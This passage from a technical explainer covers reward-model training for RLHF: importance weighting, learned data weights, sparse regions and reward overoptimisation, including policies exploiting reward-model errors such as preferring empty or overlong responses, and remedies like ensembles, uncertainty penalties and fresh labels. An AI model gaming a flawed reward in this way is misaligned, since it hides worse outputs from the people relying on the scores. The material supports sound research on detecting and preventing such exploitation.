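In the appendix's two-round runs with several powers, stronger weights did not change the result in a consistent direction, as one might expect them to if the weights were responsible.

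| Power | Weight for a ratio of $e^{100}$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

These runs used no relative weights. Adding them at a power of 0.001 gave 74.4%, compared with 64.4% for PPO in the same test. Ackermann and colleagues compare this power to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in responses of 106 tokens. But that mean corresponds to a power of 1/106, or about 0.01, so their weights were roughly ten times weaker on a logarithmic scale.

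The effect of refitting frequency doesn't support the weighting explanation either. According to the theory, the reward model should be refitted often to keep up with the policy, but more updates between refits gave better final policies. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each reset, which could hide a benefit from fresher weights.

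The experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure beats ordinary PPO, but they do not show that importance weighting improves a language-model reward model. The toy problem shows that it can help in a simple setting. A direct test would run the same procedure several times with the real weights, with equal weights, and with the real weights shuffled among the comparisons. It would then measure the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons from the current policy. Refitting and calculating the weights took 52 minutes per round, so most of the time would go to training the policies.

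### Weighting without the denominator

Weighted Preference Optimization (*WPO*, 2024) applies a related idea to DPO. It multiplies the loss on each comparison by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses, $\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)$, without dividing by their probabilities under the policy that wrote them. *WPO* derives this weight by supposing that pairs are drawn from the current policy and their labels are looked up in the existing dataset.

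Leaving out the denominator ignores how often each kind of response already appears in the data. In the earlier coverage example, the starting policy wrote fair responses 40% of the time and excellent ones 1%, while the later policy wrote them 25% and 30% of the time. If the starting policy wrote the dataset, multiplying by the later policy's probabilities gives fair responses 61% of the influence and excellent ones 2%. Also dividing by the starting policy's probabilities would restore the intended 25% and 30%. Ackermann and colleagues show that weights without the denominator are correct only if the policy that wrote the dataset gave every response the same probability.

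They still consider these weights a reasonable heuristic when nobody knows which policy wrote the responses. They also describe WPO as a consistent improvement on DPO, but it had the higher win rate in only three of their six settings, including Pythia 1B on summaries (47.0% against 43.7%). It had the lower win rate in the other three, including both chatbot tests. Their version used length-normalised weights, so the tests don't measure the effect of the full probabilities.

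### Learning the weights from a target dataset

A developer can also choose weights by their effect on the trained model, without calculating any probabilities. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this with a small set of trusted comparisons from the target distribution. They start with every weight at 1 and train the reward model on part of the data, often a tenth. They then calculate how a small change in each comparison's weight would have changed the loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights accordingly, and continue training. After each full pass, they restart the reward model but keep the weights.

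In one experiment, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained on about 155,000 human votes from Arena. The target was a set of mathematics, science and coding comparisons, labelled by qualified people or checked for correctness. Without weights, the loss on held-out target comparisons was 0.663, only slightly below the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every comparison. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. Each reward model was trained for a single pass, so this is direct evidence that weights can substantially change what a neural reward model learns under ordinary conditions.

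These weights can reflect label quality as well as topic. When the researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, the method generally lowered their weights. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human labels produced a worse reward model than the human labels alone when all labels had equal weight, but a better one with learned weights. An importance weight based on response probabilities can't correct for bad labels, because it doesn't depend on whether a label is right.

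A developer with trusted comparisons could train on them instead of using them to learn weights. Driss and colleagues tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of target comparisons between the two uses. For every total they tried, the best results came from using 250 comparisons to learn the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

Learning the weights requires several training runs, but a developer can do it on a small model. The researchers also trained a simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from the text of its prompt and responses. The rule improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, even when it had not been trained on most of their training comparisons.

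Learned weights are not guaranteed to be unbiased, and they can overfit the trusted set. In one experiment with 3,000 target comparisons, the first few adjustments reduced the loss on held-out comparisons, while later ones improved only the fit to the trusted set. The researchers evaluated reward models by their loss and by how well they ranked language models, but did not train policies with them. Nothing in the method ensures accuracy on kinds of comparison that the trusted set leaves out. If that set contains no medical comparisons, for example, the weights on medical labels could fall close to zero without raising the loss that the method minimises.

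## What goes wrong where few comparisons were made

Weights, whether calculated or learned, can only redistribute influence among labelled comparisons. A sparse region is a kind of prompt or response with few or no labelled comparisons. Some regions are sparse because users rarely ask about a topic, and others because the policy that wrote the labelled responses almost never wrote that kind of response. Training tends to move the policy into sparse regions because it makes formerly rare responses common.

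### Noise, extrapolation and missing data

A reward model's scores can be wrong because of noise where few comparisons were made. With ten labels, the scores depend heavily on which raters happened to answer.

Predicted rewards can also be wrong where few comparisons were made because a misspecified model fits the comparisons elsewhere and extends the same pattern to that region. Suppose the true reward of a response of $L$ hundred words is $L - L^2/8$, so quality peaks at 400 words. The reward model can only represent a straight line, and nearly all the labelled responses have at most 200 words. Its fitted slope is about 0.75 per extra 100 words, so it predicts that 99% of raters would prefer an 800-word response to a 200-word one, when only 18% would. A few labels on pairs of responses with 600 to 800 words barely change the slope, because the short pairs outnumber them.

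If there are no labels in or near a region, a reward model's scores there depend on its pretraining and other incidental features of its design. Two reward models can then fit every label equally well and still give different scores in that region.

These errors have different cures:

| Error | More labels, same mixture | More labels in the region | Weights | Richer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Slowly | Yes | No | No |
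| Extrapolation | No | Partly | Yes, at the expense of other regions | Yes, with enough labels in the region |
| No data | No | Yes | No | No |

In the length example, large enough weights on the long pairs would change the slope to about −0.75. The model would then rank long responses correctly and short ones incorrectly. A model that could also represent the squared length would rank both correctly, but it would need some long pairs to learn from.

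### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose raters compare a response with a fixed reference response ten times, and the true chance that they prefer it is 70%. The standard error of the fitted gap is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.69.$$

Suppose 100 equally good responses each have ten labels of their own. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest averages 2.5 standard errors, or about 1.7. The reward model therefore predicts that raters would prefer the top-scored response to a typical one 85% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The normal approximation slightly understates the problem. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the 100 responses wins all ten of its comparisons, and without a penalty on large scores its fitted score would be infinite.

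Choosing among equally good responses does no harm, but the same errors can put a worse response ahead of a better one. If a thoroughly labelled response is truly 1 point better than each of the 100, the most overestimated of them will almost certainly still score higher, even though raters would prefer the thoroughly labelled one 73% of the time.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the average overrating of the top-scored of $K$ responses is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is a bound on the variance of the errors. The overrating grows slowly with the number of responses. In this example, going from 100 responses to 10,000 raises it from 1.7 to about 2.7. Adding labels reduces it faster. With 100 responses, collecting 100 labels for each instead of ten would cut it from 1.7 to 0.55.

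### Reward overoptimisation

Training a policy on the reward is a much larger search for high scores, so it finds these errors too. Researchers had often noticed the resulting overoptimisation, but human labels were too expensive to measure it carefully. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from 90,000 of them. The researchers then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores.

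The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Best-of-$n$ means drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score, and its gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 responses, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

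Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Making four passes over the same data made no difference to the gold score, but one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also asked how much of the fall in gold score noise could explain. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, the expected true reward keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. With standard deviations of 1 for the true reward and 0.69 for the error, each extra point of score raises the expected true reward by 0.68 points. Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

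But noise concentrated in a sparse region can also make the average true reward fall as the score rises. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 99% of responses and 1 for the rest. Responses that score 4 then have an average true reward of 3.4, and those that score 5 average only 3.1, because most of the highest scores come from the noisy 1%.

More recent work finds the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write up to 512 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used a reward model to choose one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on these tasks is measured against known answers, not another reward model's scores. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling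 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO's win rates.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much a given number of labels can improve a policy. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with $\log M$. With ten times as many comparisons, it should rise by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-$n$ means about ten times as many candidates.

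The experiments varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, with labels from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although $\log M$ without the square root fitted nearly as well. Over that range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%, so extra labels of the same kind have steeply diminishing returns. The theory is pessimistic about sparse regions because it assumes that labels give no information about responses that raters never compared, whereas real reward models generalise to some extent. The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses and did not train a policy.

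### Why a low average error isn't enough

Checking that the reward model is accurate on the labelled distribution doesn't rule out such failures. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low error there doesn't guarantee a good policy.

A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of response. Suppose its average error is 0.01 on the labelled distribution. If a certain kind of response makes up one in 1,000 of that distribution, the model could overrate it by 10 points without exceeding that average. Policy training might then lead the policy to produce such responses most of the time. If every response has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough average error rules this out, but how low it must be depends on the probability of the rarest response. Some long responses are so improbable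 that no achievable error would be low enough.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove what a developer needs in addition. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the reward on the starting policy's responses, and let $C$ be the earlier measure of coverage, the largest ratio of a trained policy's probability to the starting policy's. The trained policy then falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

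$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

In the earlier example with four grades of response, the ratio was 30 if the labelled responses came from the starting policy and 6 if they came from the current one. With a typical error of 0.1 in both cases, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

The methods differ in which policies $C$ has to cover. DPO needs global coverage, which means the ratio is limited for every possible policy. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs only local coverage, which means the ratio is limited for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy.

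Song and colleagues use an example with three responses to show why DPO needs comparisons that cover more responses than reinforcement learning does. Suppose the starting policy writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third, and raters like the first two equally. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1, training might lower the implied rewards of both by 0.01. The gap between them stays at zero, as it should, so the loss on the labelled pairs doesn't change. But each probability falls from 50% to 45.2%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to a response that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses, and the penalty for writing something the starting policy never writes is infinite.

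Local coverage isn't automatic either. Even when a policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is below 1, a tenth of its outputs can be a response that the starting policy wrote once in 220,000 times. This can happen because the divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, so a single enormous ratio may hardly affect it.

### Why weights help least here

Importance weights tend to be largest where labels are few. Giving each of ten labels a weight of 50 increases their influence on the fit, but a gap estimated from them still has a standard error of 0.69. A region with no labels can't be upweighted at all.

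Weights can correct extrapolation, but only by making the model fit the region's few labels more closely, which replaces systematic error with noise. Clipping then removes much of the correction because it reduces the largest weights first, as it did for the ten long pairs in the earlier example. Off-policy corrected reward modelling is also limited by the small number of labels, since it reuses the original ones.

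### Fresh labels and random exploration

New labels on the current policy's responses are the only remedy that addresses all three errors, although a misspecified model may also need weights or more flexibility. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

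$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Using four rounds instead of one adds $1.39\,\beta d$, and gaining that much again takes 16 rounds in total. The formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and the paper that gives the formula did not test it. According to the formula, extra rounds do not reduce ordinary noise.

New labels help only if the rater judges the new responses correctly. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the reward model wrongly preferred empty responses.

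On-policy labels also leave out responses the policy no longer generates, such as the best response in Huang and colleagues' example. A developer can cover some of these by using part of the labelling budget for random exploration, such as responses drawn at a higher temperature or from older policies. Kim and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require such exploration, but it does require large enough batches.

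Exploration works best for gaps that aren't too small. If a region makes up 0.01% of the exploratory responses, only about ten of every 100,000 labels will fall in it, and it would be cheaper to write prompts or responses specifically for that region.

### Ensembles that share an error

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, in the hope that their errors cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once the policy has moved away from that data, so averaging can help. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members differed in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. But they did not eliminate the problem, because all the members shared some errors.

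Afrin and Shihab show how much this matters. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

The table applies this to the 100 equally good responses. Disagreement is the typical difference between one member's score and the average.

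| Correlation | Overrating, 5 members | Overrating, 50 members | Disagreement, 5 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is no better than two independent members. The last row is the most dangerous case, because the ensemble looks completely confident but is as wrong as a single model. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every member overrates a response by 1, their scores are the same as if the response really were 1 point better. Telling these two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer that a program can check.

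Models in an ensemble are likely to share errors in a sparse region. In the length example, every straight-line model would learn nearly the same slope and score 800 words highest. Models trained on the same ten labels would also share errors caused by chance in those labels, even if their random starting points differed. Independent labels for each model would prevent the models from sharing these chance errors, but a developer who could afford them could also train one model on all of them.

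### Penalties for uncertainty

A pessimistic method lowers the score of any response whose reward is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies such a method to best-of-$n$ sampling. The method subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each response's estimated score to get a lower confidence bound, then chooses the response with the highest bound.

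In the earlier example, a thoroughly labelled response is 1 point better than 100 others with ten labels each. If the others' true score is 0, the highest of their estimates is 1.7 by chance, and subtracting two standard errors lowers it to 0.35. If the better response has 1,000 labels, its standard error is 0.09 and its lower bound is 0.82, so the developer now makes the right choice. However, the rule would also tend to reject an excellent response of an unfamiliar kind.

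There is a theoretical reason to accept this drawback. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which an explicitly pessimistic algorithm needs data covering only one good policy, rather than every nearby policy, although the algorithm is too demanding for language models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers a more practical penalty and, assuming that the reward is linear in fixed features, relates it to training on the worst reward that is plausible given the labels.

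Subtracting standard errors from an estimate guards against overestimation only if the standard errors are realistic, and they usually aren't when the model is misspecified. In the length example with 1,000 short pairs, the straight-line model's estimated advantage for 800 words over 200 is 4.5, with a standard error of about 0.5. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 3.5, although the true difference is −1.5.

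Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from the text of ordinary responses, rather than relying on the reward model's own formula. They train it only on responses to GSM8K problems. The network predicts badly on unusual text, so they use its squared error as the penalty. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
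|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly helps, but choosing the most typical response, which ignores the reward model altogether, was the best method on two of the three tests. Typical answers are often correct on reasoning problems, so the experiment shows that avoiding strange responses is useful there. It gives less reason to expect the same gain on open-ended writing, where the most typical response may be dull.

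### Limits on drift

A developer can also use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the responses that raters labelled, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Runs with and without it had about the same gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

For DPO, the penalty needs to apply to the policy's own responses. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, applies such a penalty to fresh responses from the policy and needs no new labels. On Reddit summaries, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, it raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. HyPO works by keeping the policy out of regions with few comparisons, so it doesn't improve the reward model there.

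### Finding sparse regions before training

Finding a region with few comparisons before training the policy is much easier than working out afterwards why its responses got worse. The developer first needs to know what kinds of responses training is likely to produce. One way to preview them is to draw 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy further than best-of-64 does, so the preview will miss some regions.

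The developer can then sort the selected responses by topic, length, format and whether they refuse, and count the labelled comparisons of each kind. When labellers prefer one response in a pair about 70% of the time, the pair needs about 19 labels to bring the standard error of the estimated gap between its responses down to 0.5, and about 120 to bring it down to 0.2. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a reward model also learns about a pair from similar pairs. The counts also won't reflect any distinction the developer didn't think to make.

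Measuring distance in feature space can catch some of those. The developer finds each selected response's nearest labelled neighbours in the features of the reward model or another language model, and flags the response if they are unusually far away compared with the distances among labelled responses. If the features include length, this would flag an 800-word response in the length example, even though the reward model's standard error is small. Yu and colleagues' prediction error can serve the same purpose, but to measure label coverage the network should train on the labelled responses rather than on the policy's own, as theirs did. A low value on either measure does not prove safety, because a response that differs from a labelled one by a single "not" can mean the opposite and still lie very close to it.

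The most direct test is to have people label new comparisons of the current policy's responses and to keep these comparisons out of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends monitoring accuracy on held-out preferences, calibration and examples with extreme rewards. Random pairs alone can miss the problem because the errors that matter are concentrated among the highest-scored responses, so the developer should also pair the top-scored response to each prompt with a typical one. In the example with 100 equally good responses per prompt, the reward model would predict that the top-scored response wins 85% of these comparisons, but raters would choose it about 50% of the time. With 50 comparisons, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so even this small test would expose the error.

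If the predictions fail in one region, the developer can collect labels there and refit the reward model before training starts. If they fail everywhere, the policy has probably moved too far from the labelled outputs, and the developer needs a new round of comparisons or a tighter limit on how far the policy can move.
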